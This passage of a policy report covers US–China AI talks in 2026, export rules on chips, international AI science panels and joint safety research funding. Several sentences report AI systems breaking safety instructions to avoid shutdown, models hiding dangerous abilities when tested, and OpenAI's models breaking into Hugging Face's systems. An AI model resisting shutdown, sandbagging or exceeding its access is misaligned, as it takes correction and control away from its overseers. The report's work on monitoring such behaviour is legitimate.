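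According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company headquartered in China more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H200, the best chip that China may buy under licence, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H200s, while developers train leading models on tens of thousands of chips.

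The data centre's owner can't avoid the limit by splitting the work among linked sites. The owner also needs permission if it installs the chips for another customer and later rents them to a Chinese company. The rule also requires licences for many shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because American officials worry that buyers there will pass chips on to China.

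According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's own announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it (BIS, 2026). The law firm WilmerHale takes this unusual attribution as a sign that American agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule at all (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Bessent had spoken of differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, though he played them down after Shenzhen (The Straits Times).

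The Treasury was therefore leading the AI dialogue and writing the chip rule in the same month. Chinese officials who expected a finance minister to be softer on technology than the security agencies had reason to reconsider. They also now had a strong incentive to raise the rule in the dialogue, because their American counterpart could help change it.

China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. China could, for example, let its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States expire as scheduled at the end of November. The chip and electronics industries need all three.

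### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met anyway. Trump sat between Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose departments had both helped draft the latest restrictions. The meeting ran into an unplanned lunch, and Xi gave Trump a rare welcome at the airport.

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) contains one sentence about AI, in which Xi said that the two countries should coordinate more to guard against its safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. He attached no military conditions. Xinhua attributed the statement to Xi alone, although some reports treated it as a joint pledge. The same account used "the two sides agreed" for a plan of action for the wider relationship, and negotiators choose between "agreed" and "said" with care.

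Bessent announced the understanding on military AI the next day, but no written statement from the talks contains it. It is unclear whether the understanding covers all military decisions or only "major" operations. Bessent also did not say whether a commander must approve each strike or only the operation as a whole, a question raised in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from the Czech news site Centrum.cz.

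In a war, it would matter a great deal whether a human had to approve every target or only the operation as a whole, though an air force could honestly claim that a human was involved in either case. Suppose an air force plans 400 strikes for the first night of a campaign. If approving the operation is enough, a general signs once and software can choose the targets. If an officer has to check every target and spends two minutes on each, the checks take more than 13 hours of work, so the air force would need several officers working at once or would have to strike more slowly.

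The Lima statement is narrower than the Shenzhen understanding but stronger, because both governments published it and it refers to a decision that is easy to identify. Bessent's announcement is still useful evidence of what Washington is willing to say in public. It is weak evidence of what China accepted, because the Chinese account does not mention military operations, and a Chinese official could later deny the understanding without contradicting that account.

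Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that researchers still lack concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start, escalate or prolong a war. A practical next step would be for participants in unofficial dialogues to write some. If retired officers from both countries studied the same scenario, such as a drone's software mistaking a fishing boat for a warship, they could mark the moments when they would want a person to decide. Officials could then use such examples to draft a definition of a "major" operation.

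### The promised November exchange

Preparations for a working session continued alongside the summit. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reports in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two governments had confirmed 27 November as the date of the next AI dialogue. Their teams had been settling the agenda and participant list in person and online. The newspaper also gives yet another version of the September deadline, the fourth quarter of the year.

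It is unclear whether the delegations met that day. September's vague wording makes this harder to settle, because either government could count the leaders' conversation on 19 November as the promised exchange. On the day of the summit, a foreign journalist asked China's commerce ministry about recent economic and trade contacts. Its spokesman discussed the trade council and a new working group on agriculture, and objected to the new American restrictions, but did not mention the AI dialogue (Global Times' *China, US maintain trade communication at all levels*).

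The presidents' next chance to discuss AI is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi planned to attend (AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026)), which would make it their fourth meeting of 2026. Miami is an obvious place to announce what the delegates agreed in November, if they met. If they did not, an official preparing for the summit should ask for a new date before anything more ambitious.

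### What changes when the Treasury leads

The most obvious change is that Bessent and He are more senior than the delegates in Geneva, who had to report up through several layers. The two also meet often. The trade consultations had reached their eighth round by September 2026, whereas the Geneva format met once. A dialogue attached to meetings that will happen anyway is much less likely to lapse for lack of a date.

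The drawback is that AI shares the agenda with subjects on which progress is easier. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that farm trade was simpler to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides might want to start with something easy that shows results. He thought this could build trust, and he may be right, but ministers with little time will probably spend most of it on soybeans and tariffs. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, which will add to the pressure to deal with trade first.

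A trade forum also encourages bargaining across subjects. China could offer to report AI accidents promptly if Washington relaxed the chip rule, or threaten to stop reporting them if it did not. Diplomats can link subjects too, but Bessent and He have both on their agenda. If one side agrees to a safety measure in exchange for a trade concession, it can withdraw the measure when the concession ends.

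Neither man controls the people who would have to do much of the work. Bessent needs Lutnick's staff at the AI institute to compare ways of testing models. The Shenzhen understanding would need orders from defence ministries, and neither man commands any troops. The September summit produced a more suitable place to discuss those orders. China's foreign ministry said then that the two sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries. Officers who already meet to prevent collisions at sea could ask each other which decisions they leave to software.

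It would be sensible to keep He and Bessent as sponsors and give the detailed work to deputies from the right departments. The ministers could meet twice a year to settle disputes that the deputies can't. Between those meetings, testers and officers would talk to their counterparts, and a quarrel over tariffs would be less likely to stop the talks.

### The case against the talks, and for them

Sceptics can point out that the two governments have announced no reciprocal limits on AI development since Geneva, of the kind that the former Biden official Chris McGuire favours. In Lima, the governments confirmed a policy that both already had. After Shenzhen, one government left out of its published account a sentence that the other had said aloud.

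A vague understanding can also do harm. If American planners believed that China had promised to have a human approve every strike, they might prepare less carefully for Chinese drones that choose their own targets. This would be more dangerous if the promise didn't actually restrain China. The reciprocal limits McGuire demands would at least require both governments to say exactly what they were giving up, but Trump's refusal to slow down makes such limits very unlikely for now.

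Supporters can reply that nobody set up the dialogue to limit AI development. Bessent's stated aims were modest, and he warned that Americans "should harbor no illusions" about their differences with China. Judged by those aims, a standing contact between two senior officials and a plan for a channel are reasonable results for three months. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that working teams should now put the presidents' understandings into practice, and most sceptics would presumably agree that this still has to be done.

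The supporters' best evidence is that the talks continued despite the chip rule, at least between leaders. China suspended several sets of talks in 2022 over a visit to Taiwan, but in 2026 Xi called for closer coordination on AI on the day a major American restriction took effect. That is encouraging, but Xi had other reasons to be friendly. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that Trump was Xi's "best option" for stopping further export controls, which others in the administration wanted. A meeting of AI testers during the worst of the chip dispute would be stronger evidence than a friendly summit.

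On balance the talks look worth continuing, because they require little of either government and the two countries would badly need a working contact after a serious accident. But the sceptics are right that the leaders' statements have become broader while the texts have become weaker. Both governments need to give their delegates clearer instructions and write down what they agree, because more summits of the same kind would not fix the problem.

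### Drafting the mandate and the readout

A mandate is a written instruction that sets out what delegates will discuss, who leads and when to report back. Much of the uncertainty of autumn 2026 came from a few vague phrases that careful drafting could have made precise. The suggested wording below is illustrative.

| Wording in 2026 | What it left open | A tighter version |
|---|---|---|
| An exchange "by" or "in" November | The day, and what counts as an exchange | "The delegations will meet in person on or before 27 November." |
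| "SI" in one text, "AI" in the other | Whether both terms cover the same systems | "In this text, SI and AI have the same meaning." |
| A dialogue under the trade consultations | Whether a trade dispute can stop it | "Neither side will postpone a session because of a trade or export measure." |
| Human involvement in "major" military operations | Which operations, and how much involvement | "An officer will approve each target before a strike." |

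Neither government would give up anything by making the first two changes, so an official should insist on them. The third would be harder to get and no one could enforce it, but a government might hesitate to postpone a session if that meant breaking a published promise. The last is stricter than either military is likely to accept today, but it is still a useful first draft because a general who rejects it has to explain which targets he would leave to a machine.

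The mandate should also name the deputies who will do the work, require at least one AI tester in each delegation, and list the topics delegates may not discuss. If chips are off the agenda, both delegations need to know before they arrive. Chinese officials should also be told where else they can raise the subject, since otherwise they will reasonably raise it in the AI session.

The two sides should agree on the exact wording of every commitment in the readout, in both languages, before the leaders meet. Each government can then add its own introduction and complaints, as both did after Geneva. Each side should write "agreed" only where the other will use the same verb. If the leaders reach an understanding in conversation that is too sensitive to publish, their note-takers should compare notes and initial a short private record that day, so that any minister who later describes it on television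 can do so consistently.

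## Agreeing on the evidence

A precise mandate won't help two delegations that disagree about what AI systems can do. If they are negotiating which AI incidents to report, and one side's analysts think an AI agent can work alone for a few minutes while the other's think it can work for days, the first side will see little reason to report an agent that escapes its operator's control. Each side will also suspect that the other chose its estimate to suit its position. To avoid this, governments sometimes ask scientists for a single account of a risk before they negotiate what to do about it.

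A shared account of the evidence also helps governments that could not produce their own. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. But such a panel only summarises research that others have done. Government experts mostly see only the test results that developers choose to share, so a panel that relies on published work can't know much more. Deciding what to research next is a separate job, which scientists attempted in the Singapore Consensus.

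Whoever commissions an account of the evidence has to decide who appoints the authors, whether governments approve the text, how the authors show disagreement and how often they publish. States that want a scientific advisory body for the Biological Weapons Convention face the same choices. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

### The climate panel

The IPCC was founded in 1988 and published its first assessment in 1990. Governments signed the UN climate convention in 1992. Governments nominate experts and elect a bureau of scientists, which picks the authors from the nominees. The authors write long chapters and a short summary for policymakers.

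Governments approve the summary line by line, by consensus. They only "accept" the chapters, which means they agree that the chapters are comprehensive, objective and balanced, without debating each sentence (IPCC (2024)). After that, apart from minor edits, the authors may change a chapter only to keep it consistent with the summary, and they must list those changes in writing. A government that wants to soften a finding therefore has to concentrate on the summary. This is worth the effort because, as *The Politics of Approval* explains, sentences from the summary end up in ministers' speeches and shape climate negotiations.

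Approval is slow and contentious. In March 2023, delegates from 195 countries spent a week on one summary and finished 49 hours late. IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations, notes concerns about a "lack of inclusivity", presumably because small delegations struggle to stay two extra days. It also found that no single delegation dominated. But EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* argues that the United States, China, Saudi Arabia and other large emitters or fuel producers weakened the message.

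In return, the scientists get a text that governments find hard to disown, though even line-by-line approval doesn't guarantee their support. Bose and Raman (2018), in *Contentious issues at IPCC 1.5°C Report approval meeting*, describe long arguments over how to present gaps in knowledge and how to treat fairness between countries. They also cite a report that the United States refused to endorse the findings after the meeting adopted the summary.

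The IPCC expresses uncertainty in a fixed vocabulary. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" means at least 90%. The IPCC rates its confidence separately, according to the strength of the evidence and how much experts agree. This works well for rainfall or sea level, which have been measured for decades, but nobody has comparable data on the chance that people lose control of an AI system.

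A full IPCC assessment cycle takes six years or more, and even a special report on one subject takes about two. The IPCC held the first author meeting for its special report on cities in March 2025 and planned three rounds of review before governments approve the summary in March 2027.

### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley wanted something faster. According to the UK government, 30 nations agreed there to support an international report on the risks and capabilities of the most advanced AI. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. An interim version was ready for the Seoul summit in May 2024, six months after Bletchley, and the first full edition for the Paris summit in February 2025. The second came out on 3 February 2026, two weeks before the New Delhi summit. That edition has more than 100 authors, 220 pages and 1,451 references, according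 to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary by the think tank BISI.

Governments don't approve the text. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate experts to an advisory panel, which comments on the content. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as "technical feedback only" and endorses no policy. For the 2025 edition, the writers considered comments from nominees and companies and used some of them, so the UK government's claim that neither governments nor industry influenced the content is a little too strong. Britain commissioned the 2026 edition, and its AI Security Institute houses the secretariat, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. There is no sign that British officials changed a finding, but a government that distrusts Britain could reasonably ask for a different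 host.

Britain, China and the European Union all backed the 2026 edition. Bengio confirmed that the United States, which had backed the previous edition, declined to back this one. American delegates can now dismiss the findings more easily, even though the science is no weaker, which matters because American companies build many of the models in question. The other governments' support is also limited, since nominating an adviser doesn't commit a government to agreeing with the result.

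The reports mostly express uncertainty in words. The interim version set out areas where experts disagreed (AISI's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*). The 2026 edition often pairs a finding with its limits. For example, it reports that AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, but that leading systems still fail at some seemingly simple tasks (quoted in the blog post *AI Safety*, 2026). It also found that the evidence for several risks had grown considerably. A minister can learn the direction of change from this, but not the size of the danger. A finance ministry couldn't use the 2026 edition to find out whether the yearly chance of a disaster is above 1 in 1,500.

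The team published shorter updates between the two editions. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (November 2025) covers technical safeguards and risk management. Governments could read it about three months before the full edition.

### The UN scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created its own panel in August 2025. The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue, which receives the panel's annual report. The Assembly asked the panel for a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary of existing research, plus briefs on particular themes when the panel thinks them necessary. The panel's 40 members serve for three years. Guterres recommended them to the Assembly after three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to his *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*.

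The resolution had passed without a vote, but the United States demanded a vote on the panel's members. On 12 February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not vote. The American delegate, quoted in the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The United States opposed the panel even though two of the 40 members are American.

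Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, citing his close links to Russian institutions and a possible conflict of interest. Britain asked the members to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. Public rules would be a good answer to Ukraine's concern because they would show how much one member can block or insert.

The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel peace laureate, as co-chairs. The members first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings. Germany, Japan, Spain and the private Omidyar Network Fund helped pay for the work. Members have promised not to take instructions from any government.

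The text does not require government approval. The panel's members affirm a "broad consensus" but don't have to endorse every point. Ressa said the panel was deliberately cautious and included a finding only if it had broad scientific agreement (The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026)). This rule keeps out eccentric claims, but it can also keep out severe risks that experts still dispute, so a danger's absence from the text shouldn't reassure officials.

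The panel's mandate, like that of the Global Dialogue, excludes military subjects. The members concluded that they therefore could not assess military misuse of chemistry and biology. They can study a terrorist who uses AI to make a pathogen, but not a state weapons programme that does the same.

### Ownership, independence and speed

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
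|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses the experts** | A bureau of scientists, from government nominees | An independent chair leads the writers; governments nominate advisers | The Secretary-General recommends, the General Assembly appoints |
| **Who approves the text** | Governments, line by line for the summary | The chair and writers | The panel's members |
| **How it shows disagreement** | Fixed terms for probability and confidence | Descriptions of where experts differ | Broad consensus, with no duty to endorse every point |
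| **How often it appears** | Every six years or more, with special reports in between | Yearly, with updates | Yearly, with thematic briefs |
| **US government position in 2026** | Withdrawing | Declined to back it | Voted against the members |

| **Time to a first report** | About two years | Six months, for an interim version | Three months after the first meeting, for a preliminary version |

The IPCC gives governments the most ownership of the result, but the United States still announced in January 2026 that it would leave. Its line-by-line approval process would probably be a mistake for AI. A government whose companies build the leading models would have a strong reason to soften a finding about loss of control, and the argument could take months. It would be better for the scientists to publish first and for governments to then negotiate a single page listing the findings they accept,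 so that disagreements over that page would not delay the evidence.

In the US–China dialogue, a Chinese delegate can cite either AI report, but an American delegate would be citing a text that the US government refused to support. The two governments might do better to ask a few scientists from each country for a short note on one question, such as how to recognise an AI agent that is escaping control. The note could cite the underlying studies directly.

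### Whether a yearly report can keep up

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. Suppose a report correctly gives that length as half an hour. If the trend continues, the true figure will soon be much higher:

| Age of the evidence | If the length doubles every 7 months | If it doubles every 4 months |
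|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 40 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 1 year | 1 hour 40 minutes | 4 hours |
| 2 years | 5 hours 20 minutes | 32 hours |

The trend covers only some kinds of work and may not last. Even so, an official who relied on a year-old report could underestimate these systems by a factor of three to eight. On the IPCC's two-year schedule for special reports, the error could be more than sixtyfold.

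A yearly report is more useful for findings that go out of date slowly. For example, the UN panel explains that some models can recognise when they are being tested and might hide dangerous abilities. That warning should stay useful even after newer models replace the ones researchers studied.

Governments need shorter documents to keep up with faster changes. The UN panel published its report shortly before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the panel's next annual report is due for the Global Dialogue in May 2027 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*). It can issue a brief sooner, and it can update governments up to twice a year, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel*. The subjects it suggested in July for briefs included the environment, child safety, governance and financial markets, but not loss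 of control. The panel also offered to take on tasks that member states set, so a government that wants a brief on escaped agents should ask for one.

### Where the two AI bodies agree

Both bodies found that safeguards are not keeping up with what AI can do. The 2026 safety report concluded that methods for managing risks were improving but still insufficient. The UN panel wrote that the gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" and that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. It reported that AI systems in laboratories had broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. At the launch, Bengio said science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm, on its own or through malicious users (The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*).

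This agreement is weaker scientific evidence than it looks, because Bengio leads one body and co-chairs the other, and the UN panel cites the 2026 safety report several times. An official who presented the two reports as separate confirmations would be counting some of the same evidence twice. The UN report adds more politically than scientifically, because experts from 37 countries, including China, Russia and the United States, put their names to it.

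The UN panel was less certain about biological misuse, which it listed among the gaps in the evidence. It wrote that studies show AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use engineered pathogens, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. This evidence is enough to justify better tests and checks on DNA orders, but probably not enough to estimate the danger precisely.

### Whether panels replace decisions

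A government can put off a decision by asking for another report. The climate panel has completed six assessments since 1988, and the world's emissions are higher than when it began. Delay may do even more harm with AI because of what both bodies call the "evidence dilemma", in which officials need evidence to act well but may not get it until it is too late.

When the UN panel launched its report, Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026), and told governments not to wait. But publishing a finding does not force ministers to act, and governments can ignore a panel they never supported.

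Governments could reduce this problem by deciding in advance how they would respond to a finding. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed that one of the UN panel's working groups develop an agreed definition of risk and possible thresholds for judging it. Developers set their own thresholds, and nobody outside the companies verifies them in a standard way. Governments could agree, for instance, to meet within 30 days if the panel finds good evidence that a widely available model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. Each government would then have to announce what it will do about the model and DNA orders, or explain why it will do nothing.

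## Setting up a joint research programme

Governments that accept the AI panels' finding that safeguards are inadequate need new research, and may want to share its cost. Officials who set up a joint programme have to decide what to study, what legal form to use, who pays and how to choose projects. They also need rules on who owns the results, how to review them for security, when to publish them and how a member can leave. Settling these in roughly that order makes sense, because a government can't say how much it will pay until it knows what the money will fund.

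### Choosing the research question

A joint programme should address questions that several governments need answered and none has answered alone. Each question should be narrow enough for a reviewer to see whether a proposal addresses it. *Our priority research areas*, from the UK AI Security Institute, sets out two questions for the Alignment Project, a fund the institute leads. The first is how people can prevent AI systems from taking actions that endanger collective security, even when the systems attempt them. The second is how developers can design systems that don't attempt such actions. A tool that cuts off an AI agent's network access when it behaves oddly would fit the first question, and a training method that makes models more honest would fit the second.

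Officials can start from an existing set of research priorities, the Singapore Consensus. It came out of a meeting Singapore hosted on 26 April 2025, where more than 100 people from universities, companies and governments gathered to agree on priorities for AI safety research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2025) describes it as a "living document" that remains open to comments. The contributors came from 11 countries, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, and included researchers from American and Chinese institutions. They sorted the research into three areas: building trustworthy systems, assessing a system's risks, and monitoring and controlling it after release.

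A second meeting produced a new edition in 2026, with over 100 contributors from 13 countries. The new edition gives more attention to how society can withstand AI failures. It also covers the growth of misuse and incidents over the past year, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report*. A companion report covers how to manage the risks of autonomous agents. The change of emphasis is reassuring because it suggests that the contributors responded to events within a year.

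The Consensus mainly helps officials defend funding decisions. If a finance ministry asks why the government should fund research on monitoring agents, an official can point to a list that competing companies and scientists from rival countries helped write. But the contributors didn't have to fund any of the research, so they could easily agree to a long list of priorities. A programme with money for twenty grants will still have to leave out most of them.

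### Four ways to organise the work

The legal form decides who controls the money, and so how much a government has to trust the others.

| | Parallel national funding | Common pot | Shared laboratory | Exchange between national laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who holds the money** | Each government | A joint fund | The laboratory, or the members that build its parts | Each laboratory |
| **Usual legal form** | A memorandum between funders | A binding agreement on payments | A treaty | An agreement between laboratories, with their ministries' permission |
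| **Time to start** | Months | A year or more | Several years | Months |
| **Main strength** | No money crosses a border | The best proposals win | Members get equipment that none could afford alone | Each side keeps its secrets at home |
| **Main weakness** | One funder can sink a good project | Countries that win little complain | It is hard to change or stop | It stays small and depends on visas |
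| **Example** | Belmont Forum | Horizon Europe | CERN and ITER | Los Alamos and Sarov |

The Belmont Forum, founded in 2009, is a group of public funders of environmental research. It issues joint calls for proposals. Scientists from several countries apply as a team, and each funder normally pays for the team members from its own country. This suits finance ministries that object to common funds. But a team of Brazilian, German and Japanese scientists needs approval from three funders, and may lose the whole project if one of them has run out of money.

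Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme for 2021 to 2027, is the largest pooled research fund, with a budget of more than €90 billion. Its European Research Council judges proposals on scientific quality alone, so a small country can pay in and win no grants. Countries outside the EU can pay to join, but political disputes sometimes prevent this. British scientists were largely shut out for three years because of an unrelated dispute between the UK and the EU over trade rules for Northern Ireland.

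CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, began in 1954 with 12 European member states and now has about twice as many. Members pay cash in proportion to national income, and CERN's staff use it to build and run the accelerators. University teams, including many from non-member countries such as the United States, build large parts of the detectors with national funding. CERN's founding treaty rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public. These terms kept the rules on security and publication simple and for decades let scientists from countries hostile to each other work together. Even so, CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in November 2024 because of the invasion of Ukraine.

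ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that seven members are building in southern France: the EU, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. The EU bears about 45% of the construction cost and the others about 9% each. The members contribute roughly nine-tenths of this in kind, by manufacturing parts at home and shipping them to France. Each government can therefore tell its public that the money supports local factories, and its engineers learn how to make the parts. This arrangement was probably the only way to get all seven to sign.

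Relying on member governments to supply the parts has made ITER slow and expensive. In 2006 the members expected to start the reactor in 2016 and to spend about €5 billion on building it. In 2024 ITER's managers presented a schedule that starts research in 2034 and full fusion experiments in 2039, and construction now costs more than €20 billion. Any project this difficult would have had some of the same trouble, and the pandemic added to it. But the central team also had to fit together parts from factories it didn't control. Sections of the reactor vessel arrived with edges that didn't match well enough to weld, and cooling pipes on other parts cracked. When a part is faulty, the central team can't simply change the design and bill the supplier, because the supplier is working for a member government.

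Exchanges between national laboratories take much less to set up. In early 1992, weeks after the Soviet Union collapsed, the heads of American and Russian nuclear weapons laboratories visited each other's sites. By the following year, scientists from Los Alamos in New Mexico and from Sarov, the closed city where the Soviet Union had designed its first bomb, were running joint experiments on very strong magnetic fields. This was respectable physics that both sides knew well and neither needed to hide. Cooperation then spread to the far more important task of protecting nuclear material from theft. It shrank as relations worsened, and in 2016 Russia suspended the main agreement on nuclear research.

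### A "CERN for AI"

Scientists and politicians have often proposed a shared laboratory for AI. The American psychologist Gary Marcus called for one in 2017 because he thought neither universities nor companies would do the long, open research the field needed. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, compared a planned €20 billion investment in very large computing centres to a CERN for AI. Those centres would be more like a public utility than a laboratory, because they would rent computing power to companies as well as scientists.

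Proposals differ most in whether a joint laboratory would build the most advanced models itself or only study how to make models safe. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) discusses the second kind, an "AI Safety Project" with enough computing power and access to models for serious safety research. The case for it is fairly good. Academics can't afford to experiment on large models, companies have little reason to publish their safety work, and a laboratory with many member countries would give those without AI companies some expertise of their own.

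One objection to a joint AI laboratory is that it could not publish as freely as CERN. CERN's members could publish everything because few companies or armies had a use for its discoveries. Almost any discovery about advanced AI is worth money, and some would help an attacker. Private companies also own the strongest models and would have to agree to lend them. Ho and colleagues warn that the laboratory might draw safety researchers away from the companies whose models most need safety work.

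The time needed to build a laboratory is another problem. CERN's first accelerator started in 1957, four years after governments signed the founding treaty. Even at the slower of the growth rates that the UN panel cited, the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete would grow more than a hundredfold in that time. A laboratory designed around today's models would therefore open with the wrong equipment. The problem would be even worse for a laboratory that built its own frontier models, and such a laboratory would add another competitor to the race that many of its supporters want to slow.

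Governments could start by jointly renting computing power, giving it to safety researchers in existing institutions and seeing whether the work outgrows that arrangement. This is probably better than beginning with a treaty and a new building. Rival governments have another reason to wait, since Bucknall and colleagues judged shared infrastructure to be one of the riskier areas for them to work on together.

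### The Alignment Project

In July 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The institute runs the application process, while governments, companies and charities supply money, computing power and advice. The project did not create a new international organisation.

The programme started with just over £15 million. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists the first partners, including Canada's AI institute, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, the charity Schmidt Sciences and two British public research funders. Amazon offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI institute and three private funders joined in February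 2026 and brought the total to £27 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the total.

The first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in thirteen applications. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that the winners work in only eight countries. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and would average £450,000 if the whole £27 million went to these projects.

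Many of the winners come from outside computer science. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying what rules and incentives would keep an AI system under control, including when it should be built to forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose outcome follows a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict what kind of model will result. LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them in plain language.

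#### How it chose projects

Applicants first sent a short proposal. The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* lists five criteria: whether the work is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team can deliver it. Shortlisted applicants then spent about four weeks improving their plans with a research sponsor, a researcher from the institute. A separate panel reviewed the final application and a selection board made the decision. The sponsor had no vote. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that sponsors were excluded to avoid "advocacy bias", since they might favour proposals they had helped to write.

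This is a good design that other programmes could copy. Sponsors can help a strong idea that has a weak budget, and the panel still judges it independently. The timetable was less convincing. It allowed one week, from 10 to 17 September 2025, to sort the first applications. There were more than 800, so the reviewers must have read many quickly. The institute had planned to tell winners in November but didn't announce the grants until February.

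Two of the project's advisers had potential conflicts of interest. Bengio sits on its advisory board, and his non-profit won a grant. Zico Kolter is on the board of OpenAI, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* points out, and OpenAI later became a large funder. There is no sign that either man influenced a decision, and the rules require the institute to consider conflicts of interest throughout. In a field this small, excluding everyone with a connection would remove most of the people who understand the proposals. The programme should instead publish who withdrew from which decision.

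#### Whose money paid for what

Canada's part of the Alignment Project works more like parallel national funding than like the shared fund the project appears to be. The Government of Canada (2025) pledged C$1 million through CIFAR, about 2% of the project's present total. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reports that the money supports four projects, all led by researchers in Canada, at C$165,000 each for one year. That comes to C$660,000, or C$1.32 million if CIFAR extends all four for a second year. One project, led by Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta, aims to measure failures too rare for ordinary tests to catch.

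Under the rules, each funder may score applications by its own criteria and set its own terms, so the partners share one call for proposals and one pool of applicants without giving up control of their money. A Canadian minister can truthfully describe the spending as both international cooperation and support for Canadian science. The drawback is that no funder has to support an excellent proposal from another country.

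#### Why companies and other governments joined

Canada's minister for AI, Evan Solomon, described the partnership partly as a way to shape Canada's economic future. Economic interest is a more typical motive than concern for humanity, so an official looking for partners should be ready to offer them some economic benefit.

In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI gave three main reasons for funding the programme. Independent teams can test ideas that don't fit a company's plans. Today's main methods may fail on more advanced systems, so quite different ones are worth funding. And the institute already had a pool of proposals that experts had reviewed, so OpenAI didn't have to set up its own process. OpenAI also stated that its money has no influence on which projects win funding. Companies presumably value the good publicity too, and Amazon gains researchers who learn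 to use its computers.

The third reason is the most useful for designing a programme. Total funding grew by £12 million after the institute had collected 800 applications, because new funders could see what their money would buy. An official with a small budget could likewise run a good competition first and then take the unfunded proposals to other governments.

#### Size and staying power

The most common criticism is that the fund is too small. DIGIT, a technology news site, called £27 million a "rounding error" beside the trillions going into faster AI development. This is a fair criticism of how seriously governments and companies take the problem, but a less convincing one of the fund itself, which received far more applications than it could pay for and would presumably have spent more if it had the money.

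A more serious weakness is that the partners have made no lasting commitment. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute promised a second round that summer. By August, it had announced in *The Alignment Project* that applications were closed and a similar programme was "unlikely" in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Scientists who moved into alignment because of the first round, as the institute had hoped, now don't know whether there will be money for their next project. A treaty organisation like CERN is slow to set up, but its members can't end it simply by not announcing another funding round.

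### When to pay countries back

When governments fund research from a common pot, at least one will usually pay in more than its scientists win in grants. For example, if five governments contribute a total of $20 million and each grant costs $1 million, the pot funds the twenty proposals that reviewers rank highest, even if most of them come from country A.

| Country | Pays in | Grants if only quality counts | Grants if each country gets its money back |
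|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 million | 13 | 10 |
| B | $4 million | 4 | 4 |
| C | $3 million | 2 | 3 |
| D | $2 million | 1 | 2 |
| E | $1 million | 0 | 1 |

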